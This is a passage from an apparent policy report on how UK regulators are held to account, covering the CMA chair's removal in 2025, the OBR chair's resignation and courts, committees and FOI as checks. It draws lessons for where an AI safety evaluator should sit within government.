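The CMA had answered the Christmas Eve letter by saying it was "fully supportive" of the government's focus on growth. City AM's *‘It’s a clear message’: Reeves’ CMA scalp fires warning to regulators* reported that lawyers at CMS thought the reply largely repackaged the CMA's annual plan and lacked concrete proposals. In mid-January Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, and the heads of other regulators met Reeves to present their ideas. The BBC understood that ministers found the CMA's submission underwhelming.

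The following week, on 21 January, the government announced that Doug Gurr would become interim chair for up to 18 months. Gurr had run Amazon's UK business until 2020 and was director of the Natural History Museum. The official wording, published as *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025), was that Reynolds had "accepted the resignation" of Bokkerink. The next day, the Department for Business and Trade said in a written statement, *The Competition and Markets Authority* (2025), that the change would allow "a fresh strategic vision".

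Reeves was more direct in Davos, where she said that Bokkerink had decided to step down and had recognised that the government had "a different strategic approach" to regulation, according to The Irish News. She said it was time for him to make way for someone who shared the government's mission. Government sources told the BBC that they wanted to signal that they were serious about growth while ministers were in Davos seeking investment.

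Justin Madders, the minister responsible for the CMA, defended the change in the Commons on 22 January, in exchanges reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). He told MPs that Bokkerink "did not get sacked; he resigned". Later in the same session he said, "After conversations, we have decided that new leadership is needed". The two answers are hard to reconcile, because the second implies that ministers, rather than Bokkerink, decided he should leave.

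Baroness Gustafsson also rejected the word "sacking" in a Lords debate five days later (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Few people outside government agreed. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, later put it to Gurr that his predecessor "was effectively removed".

### The legal grounds for removal

Schedule 4 allows the Business Secretary to remove a CMA chair on any of three grounds:

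- incapacity
- misbehaviour
- failure to carry out the chair's duties

Ministers did not allege any of these grounds, which do not include disagreement about how to promote growth. Their announcement credited Bokkerink with delivering all five priorities he had set himself on taking the job, including a new board and a single strategy. That would have made it hard for them to argue that he had failed in his duties.

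If Bokkerink had refused to go, ministers would probably have had to wait for his term to end in 2027 or ask Parliament to change the law. If they had removed him over strategy anyway, he could have challenged the decision in court as outside their powers, and he would have had a strong case. But Schedule 4 also lets a chair resign at any time, without needing grounds, by writing to the minister.

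Bokkerink has not said publicly why he agreed. A chair whom ministers openly distrust has little to gain from staying, since the same ministers choose the rest of the board and have a large say over its funding. He also had a reason to leave on good terms, because he had been promised another leadership role in public life when the announcement was made. The statutory grounds protect only a head who is willing to stay against the government's wishes, and few people would want to do that for two and a half years.

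Even so, the protection has some value. Ministers had to get a signature, and Bokkerink could publish a long statement defending his record as he left. The head of an in-house agency can have less security. In 1995, for example, the Home Secretary dismissed the director general of the Prison Service.

### Merger decisions and the panel

Much of the anger at the CMA concerned mergers. In 2023 it blocked Microsoft's $69 billion takeover of Activision Blizzard, a games company, and approved the deal only after Microsoft restructured it. It also took a long time to approve the merger of the mobile networks Vodafone and Three. Lord Lansley told the Lords that newspapers had connected the Microsoft case with Bokkerink's departure.

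Yet the chair of the CMA does not decide such cases. CMA staff look at a merger first. If it raises serious concerns, the case passes to a group of at least three members of the independent panel for an in-depth investigation, known as phase 2. The Enterprise Act 2002 gives this group the CMA's powers for the rest of the inquiry. Schedule 4 requires it to act independently of the CMA's board.

The chair chooses the group's members but can remove one only if the member will be unable to do the work for a substantial period or has an interest that makes it inappropriate to continue, not for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. The Business and Trade Committee's *Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority* (2026) records Gurr saying at his parliamentary hearing that he was "legally not permitted to have any involvement" in the panel's decisions.

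Removing the chair therefore could not hold anyone to account for the outcome of an in-depth merger case, because he had no vote in those cases and the panel members who decided them kept their places. Andrew Griffith, the Conservative business spokesman, made a similar point about the CMA's daily work. He said that he wanted fewer regulators, but that a part-time chair with no executive role was a curious place to start. Cardell, who ran the organisation and had taken its ideas to Reeves, remained in her post.

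It was fair to hold Bokkerink responsible for the board's strategy. The board sets the CMA's annual plan, decides which markets to study and takes the main decisions about large digital companies. It had published a draft plan for consultation the week before he left. If ministers thought the plan did too little for growth, they could reasonably blame him.

But ministers never said what was wrong with the CMA's previous approach. Lord Fox, a Liberal Democrat, asked which of the CMA's decisions over the previous two years would have been different under the new approach, and how much extra growth they would have produced. Gustafsson replied that the government was not reviewing decisions case by case. In Bovens's terms, Bokkerink faced a consequence without first having to explain his conduct to a forum that would judge it in public. MPs could not examine ministers' judgement of him either,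 because ministers denied having dismissed him.

The timing makes this worse, because the government replaced the chair at the same time as it announced that it would soon consult on a new steer. Bokkerink lost his job over a change of direction that ministers had not yet written down, so nobody can know whether he would have followed it.

### The arguments over the change of chair

Several Labour members welcomed firmer ministerial control but wanted different results from it. Lord Watts complained that regulators appointed under the Conservatives had neither protected the public nor boosted the economy. Sharon Hodgson, who had campaigned against ticket touts for 15 years, wanted "much stronger and clearer ministerial oversight" of the CMA so that it would take tougher action against businesses. Luke Charters wanted faster approvals, because he thought the CMA had taken far too long over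 the merger of Vodafone and Three and so delayed better mobile coverage. A minister who took control might satisfy only one of Hodgson and Charters.

At his hearing, Gurr argued more generally that independent experts should decide individual cases, but that an elected government should decide how much weight to give growth, consumer protection and other aims. Without a clear steer, he said, a regulator has to set its own priorities, which nobody accountable to Parliament has approved. This is a serious argument, because competition law leaves room for choice about which markets to examine and how much risk to take, and voters can't remove a regulator that chooses badly.

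Stanley, the former head of the Competition Commission, wrote that the decision implicitly threatened the independence of all regulators, not only the CMA. He also argued that ministers were wrong to treat a pro-competition regulator as an obstacle to growth, because competition forces companies to innovate. Baroness Wheatcroft asked in the Lords whether the pursuit of short-term growth risked repeating the light-touch financial regulation that came before the 2008 crash. Jacqueline Vallat, a competition lawyer at CMS, called the removal "perhaps the most overtly political move" of recent times. She thought it a little unfair, because a regulator can act only within its legal remit.

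Bokkerink defended himself on the same ground. In his leaving statement, he pointed out that the CMA had a statutory duty to promote competition for the benefit of consumers, and that Parliament had recently chosen to strengthen its powers. He warned against authorities that were "vulnerable to short term expediency or vested interests". City AM's *Ousted CMA chair Bokkerink defends tenure* reports a longer defence he made in February. He argued that he had pressed for the removal of government rules that held back competition, such as those on housebuilding and airport slots. He added that investors price in the risk of political intervention and may stay away if it is high.

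Bokkerink offered no figures for that effect in the passages City AM quotes, and ministers offered none for the growth they expected. On the constitutional question, Gurr's argument is a better case for steering a regulator than for removing its head. A government that wants a regulator to change its priorities can publish the new ones, ask the chair how the board will respond, and object if the answer is poor, but ministers skipped these steps.

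### Gurr's confirmation and the conditions MPs set

Making Gurr an interim chair postponed Parliament's usual check on the appointment. City AM's *CMA chair pledges to speed up decision-making after government backlash* explains that the Business and Trade Committee questions the government's candidate for permanent chair before ministers confirm the choice, but cannot veto it. Gurr did not face that hearing until 24 February 2026, after 13 months as interim chair.

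The committee published its findings two days later, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Pre-appointment hearing with the Government's preferred candidate* (2026). It concluded that Gurr had the competence and independence to do the job. But he was the only candidate under consideration, which the committee called "not the hallmark of a robust recruitment process", according to openDemocracy. The department rejected the criticism. Macfarlanes lists what the committee asked ministers to do:

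- state in the steer that the pursuit of growth must not risk market concentration that weakens competition or harms consumers
- reaffirm the CMA's independence in individual decisions
- make clear that they expected it to use its new digital powers rigorously
- consider requiring Gurr to stand aside from any decision on designating Amazon as a company with strategic market status, which would let the CMA set rules for its conduct

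Ministers confirmed Gurr for five years the next day. None of the requests bound them, and Macfarlanes thought the government was unlikely to amend its steer, since a government generally issues only one per Parliament.

The committee did get a result on Amazon. At the hearing Byrne asked Gurr three times whether he would stand aside. Gurr would commit only to looking at each case, and said all the advice so far was that he had no reason to stand aside. Byrne told him public perception would be a problem. Less than three weeks later Gurr wrote to a parliamentary committee that he would take no part in the board's decision on whether to prioritise an investigation of cloud services, a market in which Amazon is one of the largest suppliers. MLex's *Gurr to step aside from UK cloud market probe decision* (2026) gives his reason as avoiding a perceived conflict of interest. MPs had no power to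 order this, but Gurr changed his position after having to answer their questions about it in public.

The CMA's conduct had also changed by then. Cardell described its new approach as "not competition for its own sake, but in service of national priorities". In the 2025–26 financial year it opened fewer first-stage merger cases than in any other year of the current system. Gurr told MPs that the CMA had blocked one merger in 2024, none in 2025 and one in early 2026.

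These figures fit the critics' fear that the removal made the CMA timid, but they are weak evidence of it. The number of cases depends partly on how many deals companies propose, and a difference of one blocked merger is too small to interpret. The steer and the staff shortage also tended to reduce intervention. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), issued in October, would give Microsoft strategic market status over its business software, so the regulator had not simply given up on confronting large technology companies.

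### Changing the law or the body itself

Ministers who cannot get what they want from a regulator's leaders can try to change the regulator itself. Parliament created the CMA by merging the Office of Fair Trading with the Competition Commission under the 2013 Act. In March 2025 Starmer's government announced that it would abolish the Payment Systems Regulator and give its work to the FCA. The government needed legislation to do this because an Act had set up the regulator, a protection that AISI lacks.

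Smaller legal changes can matter just as much. In early 2026 the Department for Business and Trade proposed to abolish the CMA's independent panel as the decision-maker in phase 2 cases. Gurr supported the idea, mainly for the sake of accountability. MPs can question the CMA's chair and chief executive, and ministers can give the board a steer, but he told the committee that "literally no line" ran from either to the panel's decisions, which he called a "broken link of accountability". He also thought the two-stage system was slow and confusing to foreign companies.

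The department's model was the CMA's newer system for digital markets, in which the board or one of its committees takes the main decisions. Such a committee must include either two non-staff board members, or the chair and one non-staff board member. At least half of the committee must be panel members or non-staff board members. Experts would therefore still decide merger cases, but they would have to take account of the board's priorities.

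Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, said that well-known law firms had questioned the plan because it could give the government more influence. Removing Bokkerink gave ministers no hold over the panel, because he had none himself. The digital rules, however, allow a chair to sit on the deciding committee, although Gurr said he had never done so. If merger decisions moved to similar committees, pressure on the chair could affect individual cases. The reform would repair the link Gurr described, but it would also give ministers a new use for the threat of dismissal.

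The CMA backed most of the proposals in March 2026 but objected to one that would have required ministers to approve changes to its main guidance documents. Guidance tells companies how the CMA will apply the law, so this power would have given ministers a say in every future case.

The panel's role is set in statute, so ministers cannot abolish it without Parliament. However, Schedule 4 lets the Business Secretary change by regulation which digital decisions the CMA's board must make itself or give only to a suitable committee, if both Houses approve. These regulations receive more scrutiny than Bokkerink's removal did, because MPs and peers vote on a published text before it takes effect.

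### The resignation at the Office for Budget Responsibility

Richard Hughes left the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) for a different reason. The OBR is an independent public body that forecasts the economy and the public finances. It is not a regulator, but its usefulness, like that of an AI evaluator, depends on people trusting its findings.

On 26 November 2025, the OBR's Budget forecast became available online before Reeves began her speech. It disclosed the main tax and spending measures, which news agencies reported while MPs were still waiting to hear them. An investigation led by the OBR's non-executive members found that outsiders had guessed the document's web address, and that the website had not kept the file private before publication. The investigators called the early release the worst failure in the OBR's 15-year history. Hughes, the OBR's chair, resigned on 1 December,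 the day their report came out.

Unlike Bokkerink's resignation, Hughes's came after the failure was publicly known, investigators had explained it, and he had accepted responsibility in public. He had not set up the website himself, but he took the blame because he led the body, much as a minister might for a mistake in a department.

Politics may have played some part in Hughes's resignation. Three days earlier, the OBR had published details of the forecasts it gave the Treasury before the Budget, and Reeves's opponents used them to accuse her of misleading the public about the public finances. Some of them suspected that his departure suited her. But the leak was serious enough to explain the resignation on its own, and his reason for resigning was publicly known.

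The OBR's chair also has stronger legal protection than the CMA's, because the Chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair. The committee did not use this power when Hughes left because, like Bokkerink, he resigned.

### What a dismissal can secure

Removing a head works reasonably well as a penalty for an operational failure, once someone has established what happened. It shows that the failure had consequences and lets a new leader start with more trust, but it does not fix the fault. The OBR still needed a more secure way to publish its forecasts, and Hughes's successor would have faced the same risk without one.

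When the dispute is about policy, removing the head can change the regulator's direction if the head controls its priorities. At the CMA, the removal also sent a warning to every other regulator. That warning has a drawback for ministers as well as a benefit. A head who expects to lose the job over an unwelcome strategy may start guessing what ministers want before they say it. MPs cannot then question a minister about the instruction, because no minister gave one.

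A list of grounds for removal would protect the head of a frontier AI regulator from open dismissal but not from pressure to resign. The select committee veto that the Institute for Government recommends has the same gap. Parliament could narrow it by requiring both the minister and the departing head to publish their reasons whenever a term ends early. A government could still replace someone whose strategy it disliked, but it would have to give MPs a reason they could test.

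## How are other UK regulators held to account when ministers stand back?

Each UK regulator has its own rules on appointment, dismissal and appeal. Some heads have stronger protection from ministers than Marcus Bokkerink had at the CMA, and others have almost none. Where ministers stay out of a regulator's work, select committees, auditors, judges and members of the public who request documents have to check it instead.

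### Five bodies compared

The table covers the five UK bodies whose work is closest to AI oversight, including Ofcom and the FCA. The Information Commission regulates data protection, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) licenses medicines. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises on cyber security but is not a regulator. The entries are based on the Acts that govern each body and, for the MHRA, its framework agreement with the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC).

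| Body | Legal form | Who appoints the head | Grounds for removal | Power of direction | Funding | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Statutory corporation | Minister, for the chair | Include misbehaviour, unfitness and conflicts of interest | Limited purposes, such as national security and public safety | Mostly industry fees | A specialist tribunal, usually on judicial review principles |
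| Information Commission | Statutory corporation | The King, on a minister's recommendation, for the chair | A vote of both Houses, after a minister reports serious misconduct, unfitness or a similar failing | None over its regulatory decisions | Mostly fees from organisations that handle personal data | First-tier Tribunal, on the merits |
| FCA | Company with powers from an Act | Treasury, for the chair and chief executive | Incapacity, serious misconduct or conflicting interests | Narrow, such as an order to hold an investigation | Fees from financial firms | Upper Tribunal, on the merits in disciplinary cases |
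| MHRA | Executive agency, legally part of DHSC | DHSC's permanent head, for the chief executive; the minister, for the chair | Chair: misbehaviour or neglect of duties. Chief executive: civil service employment rules | Ministers can order it to correct poor performance | Mostly fees | High Court, on whether the decision was lawful |
| NCSC | Part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency | No rule in statute; the Foreign Secretary appoints GCHQ's director | None in statute | GCHQ works under the Foreign Secretary's authority | The intelligence agencies' budget | None against its advice |

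The NCSC is the most like AISI, because it gives expert advice from inside government and cannot compel companies to follow it. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which is overseen by the Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of MPs and peers who can see secret material. The Prime Minister can remove sensitive passages from the committee's reports. A similar arrangement would let a few members of Parliament examine findings about AI models that ministers consider too dangerous to publish.

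At the other extreme, the head of the data protection regulator has the strongest protection from removal in the table. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, the Information Commissioner could be removed only by a vote of both Houses, and the chair of the new Commission has the same protection. In February 2026, the last Commissioner's own office commissioned an independent investigation into his conduct. Scroxton (2026) reported in *ICO strips commissioner Edwards of responsibilities in HR inquiry* that the Commissioner, John Edwards, had temporarily lost his responsibilities during the investigation. Parliament did not use its power to remove him.

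Edwards resigned in June after the investigation upheld several allegations. Civil Service World's *John Edwards resigns as information commissioner after investigation finds 'case to answer'* (2026) quotes his admission that he had sometimes "exercised poor judgement" and made inappropriate jokes.

He was still held to account despite his protection from ministers, but the process relied on his own organisation to investigate him. This was awkward because the regulator was legally a corporation sole, in which one office-holder has all the powers. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with the Information Commission, whose board makes decisions collectively. DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) marked the handover on 30 September.

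Lisa Nandy, the minister whose department sponsors the Commission, then appointed the barrister Karon Monaghan KC to review its culture and governance. Nandy (2026) explains in *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance* that the investigation had looked at one man's behaviour and not at the conditions around it. Monaghan will also examine how the Commission handles staff concerns and how it works with Nandy's department.

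### How the MHRA licenses medicines

The MHRA shows how an in-house regulator with binding powers can work. A company generally needs a licence to sell a medicine in the UK, and the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 let a "licensing authority" grant one. That authority is the Health Secretary, Northern Ireland's health minister, both of them together, or MHRA officials acting for them. Under the Carltona principle, an official's refusal of a licence is therefore legally a minister's decision.

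Ministers rarely take part in practice. The MHRA's scientists assess the company's evidence on safety, quality and effectiveness. A refusal on any of those grounds takes several steps:

1. Officials who are minded to refuse must first consult an expert committee, usually the Commission on Human Medicines.
2. If the committee provisionally agrees with them, the company can argue its case in writing or in person.
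3. The committee gives its final advice, which does not bind the officials.
4. Officials decide in the minister's name. A company that disagrees can ask for a hearing before an independent reviewer, and can later ask the High Court to rule on whether the decision was lawful.

The decision to authorise the first Covid-19 vaccine legally belonged to ministers, although scientists judged the evidence. On 2 December 2020 the government announced that it had accepted the MHRA's recommendation to authorise the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine, and the Health Secretary answered questions about the decision in the Commons that day.

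Under the framework agreement, the MHRA has "operational autonomy in its regulatory decisions". It may publish its scientific judgement of the evidence and speak to the media about technical matters without approval, but it must tell DHSC in advance about announcements that affect the government. Its chief executive can raise concerns directly with the Health Secretary or the Chief Medical Officer. DHSC states that the agreement gives neither side any legal powers, so a later minister could rewrite all these terms without asking Parliament.

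The procedure around each decision makes interference difficult. A Health Secretary who wanted to license a medicine for political reasons would have to apply the criteria in the regulations, probably against written advice from the MHRA's scientists. A court could examine the record of the decision, and the minister could not blame an independent regulator. But the minister appoints the members of the Commission on Human Medicines, and could gradually choose experts who were more likely to agree.

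Protection from dismissal is weaker and partly misplaced. The minister can remove the MHRA's chair only for misbehaviour or failure to carry out the chair's duties, but the chair leads a board that only advises. The chief executive, a civil servant, is formally responsible for the agency.

Ministers also control the MHRA's priorities and fees. They approve its business plan, and the Health Secretary proposes changes to its statutory fees, which need the consent of the Treasury and Parliament. If the MHRA performs badly, ministers can order it to take particular steps. If it fails to comply, the Health Secretary can bring in another body to help do its work.

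Parliament could copy this design for AI by making a minister the licensing authority for the most capable models and requiring officials to consult an expert committee. The minister would be answerable to MPs for every licence. But this design might protect science less well in AI than in medicine. Drug assessors can rely on decades of agreed methods for clinical trials, whereas tests of frontier models are new and experts disagree about what they prove. A minister would find it easier to justify a politically convenient decision when the evidence is less settled.

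### Protected findings inside a department

The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) is part of the Department for Transport, but its findings have legal protection. Its inspectors, who are civil servants, investigate crashes and serious near misses to prevent more of them, and leave questions of blame to the courts.

An EU regulation of 2010, which the UK kept after Brexit, gives the inspectors unrestricted authority over how they run an investigation and forbids them to take outside instructions on it. They can enter a crash site, take wreckage and records, and require witnesses to give evidence. They must publish their final report, within a year if possible. Anyone who receives one of their safety recommendations must reply within 90 days and explain any decision not to act.

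The law protects some evidence even from the police. After a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham airshow in 2015, killing 11 people, Sussex Police asked the High Court to order the AAIB to hand over material about the flight. In 2016 the court allowed the release of cockpit film but not of the pilot's interviews with inspectors, because witnesses might be less frank in future if the police could use what they said. The AAIB has no separate legal personality, so the defendant was the Secretary of State for Transport.

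A government could protect AISI's findings in the same way without moving it out of the Cabinet Office. This would take an Act giving the institute's scientists control of their tests and a duty to publish, with an exception for dangerous details. Ministers would still control AISI's budget and leadership, as they do the AAIB's. The AAIB also has the support of the international convention on civil aviation, which obliges states to keep accident investigation independent, but no equivalent treaty covers AI testing.

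### Select committees and auditors

Most select committees cannot reverse a regulator's decision or dismiss anyone, so they depend on publicity and persuasion. They also have a lot to cover, since the UK has around 90 regulators.

The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee examined this system in 2023. Its report, *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024), found that Parliament's scrutiny of regulators was "reactive and piecemeal, rather than systematic and routine". The committee attributed this to the number of regulators, the difficulty of judging their performance, and parliamentary committees' lack of time and staff. Members tended to investigate a regulator once it was in the news, by which time the harm had usually happened.

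The committee also found that many regulators were hard to judge because Parliament had given them too many objectives without ranking them. A regulator told to protect consumers, encourage investment and support growth can defend almost any decision by pointing to one of the three. Ministers' strategic guidance often made this worse by listing everything the government cared about without settling the trade-offs.

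Bokkerink gave evidence to the inquiry in November 2023, just over a year before he left the CMA. In the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he said that no politician had tried to influence the CMA, and that he would tell the committee if the Treasury ever made the regulator's funding depend on a particular decision. His main complaint was that ministers took so long to appoint board members that the CMA had come close to having too few to take decisions. The committee found the same problem elsewhere, and asked ministers to explain any board vacancy left open for more than three months.

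Its main proposal was an Office for Regulatory Performance, an independent statutory body that would help select committees examine regulators regularly. The committee did not want to give the job to the National Audit Office, which audits public bodies and reports to Parliament, because the extra work would strain its resources and make its role less clear. The National Audit Office can examine how well a body uses its money but may not question the merits of the underlying policy. For example, its auditors could ask whether AISI gets good value from its computers, but not whether ministers chose the right priorities for its research.

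The committee wanted ministers to explain publicly any appointment that a select committee had declined to endorse, and any decision not to reappoint the head of an important regulator. It also noted that after the 2008 financial crisis, the Commons Treasury Committee placed its own specialist advisers inside the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's forerunner, to review the regulator's reports on failed banks. MPs could do the same at an AI evaluator, since few of them could interpret its technical records alone.

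The Department for Business and Trade did not send a minister to give evidence to the inquiry, and peers noted that its written submission was brief and avoided their questions. The department blamed ongoing consultations, but the committee did not accept this excuse. In *House of Lords report provides clear direction for regulatory reform*, Bishop agreed with the committee's diagnosis but thought some proposals needed more detail. She also warned that the government's limited engagement made a favourable reply uncertain.

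Ministers formally responded to the committee's report on 16 May 2024, according to the House of Lords' *Industry and Regulators Committee* page. Rishi Sunak called a general election six days later. Lord Hollick brought the report to the Lords that September, in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Watchdogs (Industry and Regulators Committee Report)* (2024). The proposed Office for Regulatory Performance appears to have gone no further.

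Committees have since examined AI regulation directly, but slowly. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, began an inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions, including some with regulators. It published its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), fourteen months later, after Burnham's reorganisation had begun. The committee found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but none coordinates the work, so some victims cannot get redress. MPs would have trouble holding any one regulator responsible for a harm that falls between several of them.

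### Freedom of information

Members of the public can investigate a regulator themselves. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a public body for information it holds, and the body normally has 20 working days to release it or give a legal reason for refusing. Someone who is refused can complain to the Information Commission, which can order disclosure, and either side can appeal to a tribunal.

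The Freedom of Information Act is weaker against in-house bodies in two ways. Its exemption for the making of government policy covers departments but not arm's-length regulators such as Ofcom. A cabinet minister can also veto an order to disclose information that a department holds, although the Supreme Court narrowed this power in 2015 when it allowed the release of letters from the then Prince Charles to ministers. Both rules apply to AISI's records because a request for them is legally a request to the Cabinet Office. GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, is outside the Act.

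The MHRA is in a similar position to AISI. Its own staff answer freedom of information requests, but DHSC is the public authority in law, and each must consult the other before releasing anything that affects both. A journalist could still obtain a document that embarrassed ministers, but the ministers would probably know about the release in advance.

The Information Commission must also answer requests about itself, because the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026) put it on the list of bodies that the Freedom of Information Act covers. It therefore rules on complaints about its own refusals, and the tribunal is the first outside body to review those refusals. The regulations also keep it within the remit of the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints of poor administration referred by MPs.

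For an AI evaluator, the Act's exemptions may matter more than the right to request information. Developers share details of unreleased models in confidence, and a description of how a model helped with a cyber-attack could itself be dangerous. The Act has exemptions for confidential information, commercial interests and national security, and many of AISI's most important findings would fall under at least one.

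### Judicial review and merits appeals

In judicial review, a court checks whether a public decision was lawful, rational and fairly made. If the court finds a fault, it usually cancels the decision and sends it back to the regulator, which may reach the same result again by following the proper process. In a merits appeal, a tribunal can look at the evidence afresh and replace the regulator's decision with its own.

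Companies usually prefer merits appeals, because they can argue that the regulator's decision was wrong. Regulators have reason to prefer judicial review, which leaves technical judgements to their own experts. Parliament has given companies fined by the Information Commission a merits appeal, but those penalised by Ofcom under the Online Safety Act 2023 can appeal only on judicial review principles. In a merits appeal over a frontier model, judges would have to weigh test results on which specialists disagree, so a tribunal hearing appeals against an AI regulator would need technical members.

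Appeals do more to stop a regulator from being too strict than too lenient. A company can appeal against a fine, but someone harmed by a product that the regulator ignored generally cannot appeal against its failure to act. That person, or a campaign group, can seek judicial review, but judges give regulators wide freedom to choose which cases to pursue. Select committees are often a more useful check on a regulator that is too lenient.

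### The Clearview AI case

Clearview AI's long dispute with the data protection regulator shows how courts check a regulator when no minister is involved. The US company collects photographs of faces from the public internet and keeps tens of billions of them in a searchable database. A client, such as a foreign police force, uploads a picture of someone, and Clearview's software returns similar faces along with links and other details.

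In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it held. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, arguing that the Commissioner had no power over it and that the decision was wrong. The tribunal considered the question of power first and found for Clearview in October 2023 (11KBW, *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*). It accepted that data protection law could reach a company abroad that handled data about people in the UK, but held that Clearview's work for foreign governments fell outside the law's scope.

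The Commissioner obtained permission to appeal in January 2025. Three judges of the Upper Tribunal overturned the ruling that October, in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). They held that the exclusion Clearview relied on covers only activities that EU member states had kept for themselves, and that it did not protect a private company just because its clients did police or security work. The judges also rejected the Commissioner's own reading of the exclusion.

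They also interpreted "behavioural monitoring" broadly. Such monitoring brings a foreign company within the law, and it can consist of automatically gathering and sorting people's data for later use, even if no human watches them. The law also covers a company whose work relates to its clients' monitoring. Both points could matter for AI developers abroad whose systems process data about people in the UK.

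The Upper Tribunal sent the question of whether Clearview deserved the fine back to the First-tier Tribunal, but in December 2025 it gave Clearview permission to go to the Court of Appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026) confirms that the Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026, with the Information Commission now the respondent. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

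Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether work for foreign states puts it outside the law's scope. Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator in the case, argues that only states can claim state immunity, and that Clearview must lose the whole appeal if the court finds that the company does the monitoring itself.

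The process has worked as a check on power. The regulator has had to justify its legal authority in public, at three levels of court, against well-funded opponents, and nobody could get a minister to settle the matter instead. The appeal system also corrected what the Upper Tribunal judged to be a serious legal error, although this took two years.

The appeal process has been a very slow way of protecting the public. When the Upper Tribunal ruled, 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* said the delay of almost three and a half years vividly showed how hard it is to regulate global technology companies. The delay is now more than four and a half years, and no tribunal has yet ruled on whether the fine was justified. TikTok also appealed against a £12.7 million fine for unlawfully using the data of more than 1.4 million children. It lost in August 2026, more than three years after the Commissioner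 imposed the penalty, according to *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine* (Harris-Davison, 2026).

A company that appeals against a data protection fine does not have to pay until the appeals are over, and it can usually delay complying with an enforcement notice too. That is fair to a company that may turn out to be right, but frontier AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a regulator's order to withhold one could be obsolete before a tribunal rules. Parliament could let urgent safety orders take effect during an appeal and set the tribunal a short deadline, so that a developer with a good case would not have to wait years to release its model.

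## Does an in-house body give clearer answerability?

Courts, auditors and select committees do most of the checking on a regulator when ministers don't intervene in its work. Supporters of in-house bodies doubt that any of these can replace an elected minister who has to defend a decision in the House of Commons.

### The case for putting a minister in charge

Their argument has five steps:

1. Someone has to decide how much risk from AI the public should accept in return for its benefits. Scientific expertise cannot settle that choice, because some people gain from it and others lose.
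2. Voters can remove the government that made the choice, but they cannot remove the board of a regulator.
3. Inside a department, officials answer to a minister and the minister answers to Parliament, so MPs know whom to question.
4. A minister cannot blame a separate body for a decision that the department made.
5. Officials inside government can see secret intelligence and can get an urgent decision from a minister within hours.

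The political scientist Herman Finer defended the core of this argument in 1941, in a dispute with Carl Friedrich of Harvard. Friedrich thought government had become too technical for politicians to supervise closely, and that professional standards and the judgement of fellow experts would keep officials responsible. Finer replied that such officials would decide for themselves what the public needed. He wanted elected representatives to direct officials in as much detail as was technically possible.

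MPs have applied part of the argument to AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". A government could follow that principle and still leave model testing to a separate body.

Ministers have defended AISI's place in government on the grounds that it is effective there. In February 2026 Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether there was a plan to give the institute a basis in statute. He replied that no other institute had such good access to models before release, and that he had seen no reason to redesign it, though he would keep the question under review. In the same answer, recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he called the assessment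 of national security risks "a very important function to have inside government", but did not mention who answers for AISI.

Narayan came closer to a general defence in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He described the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little, he said, because the state lacked the means to enforce them. He concluded that new technology calls for expert public institutions as well as new laws, and presented AISI as one such institution. But the factory inspectorate later moved out from under ministers, becoming part of the arm's-length Health and Safety Executive in 1975.

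### NHS England and the 2025 review

Starmer's government made this argument about a much larger body, NHS England, which ran the health service day to day. Parliament created it through the Health and Social Care Act 2012, partly to keep ministers out of daily decisions. On 13 March 2025 Starmer announced he would abolish it and move its work into the Department of Health and Social Care, which he described as "bringing management of the NHS back into democratic control". He also objected to paying for two layers of bureaucracy, since each organisation had its own communications and strategy teams.

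His complaint about duplication was stronger than his claim about democracy. The 2012 Act kept the Health Secretary responsible to Parliament for the health service, and a 2022 Act added a general power to direct NHS England. MPs questioned health ministers about waiting lists throughout NHS England's existence. Abolition would stop ministers from replying that NHS England had made the decision, which is a real gain. But it could also leave MPs with less information. Ministers had to publish their objectives for NHS England and lay them before Parliament, whereas they can give orders inside a department without publishing anything. NHS England's chief executive also answered to the Public Accounts Committee for its spending.

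Ministers needed an Act to complete the merger and aimed to finish by April 2027. They planned to cut the combined staff by about half, and in November 2025 the Treasury let the NHS overspend by around £1 billion to pay for redundancies, including some at the local boards that plan services. The target date is still ahead, so nobody can yet compare ministers' answers before and after the change, and the reform so far is evidence only of what Starmer's government believed about answerability.

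In April 2025 Pat McFadden, the Cabinet Office minister, extended the same reasoning to every arm's-length body. He reviewed whether ministers had enough control over nationally important policy and whether each body duplicated other work. A need for independent advice could still justify keeping a body separate.

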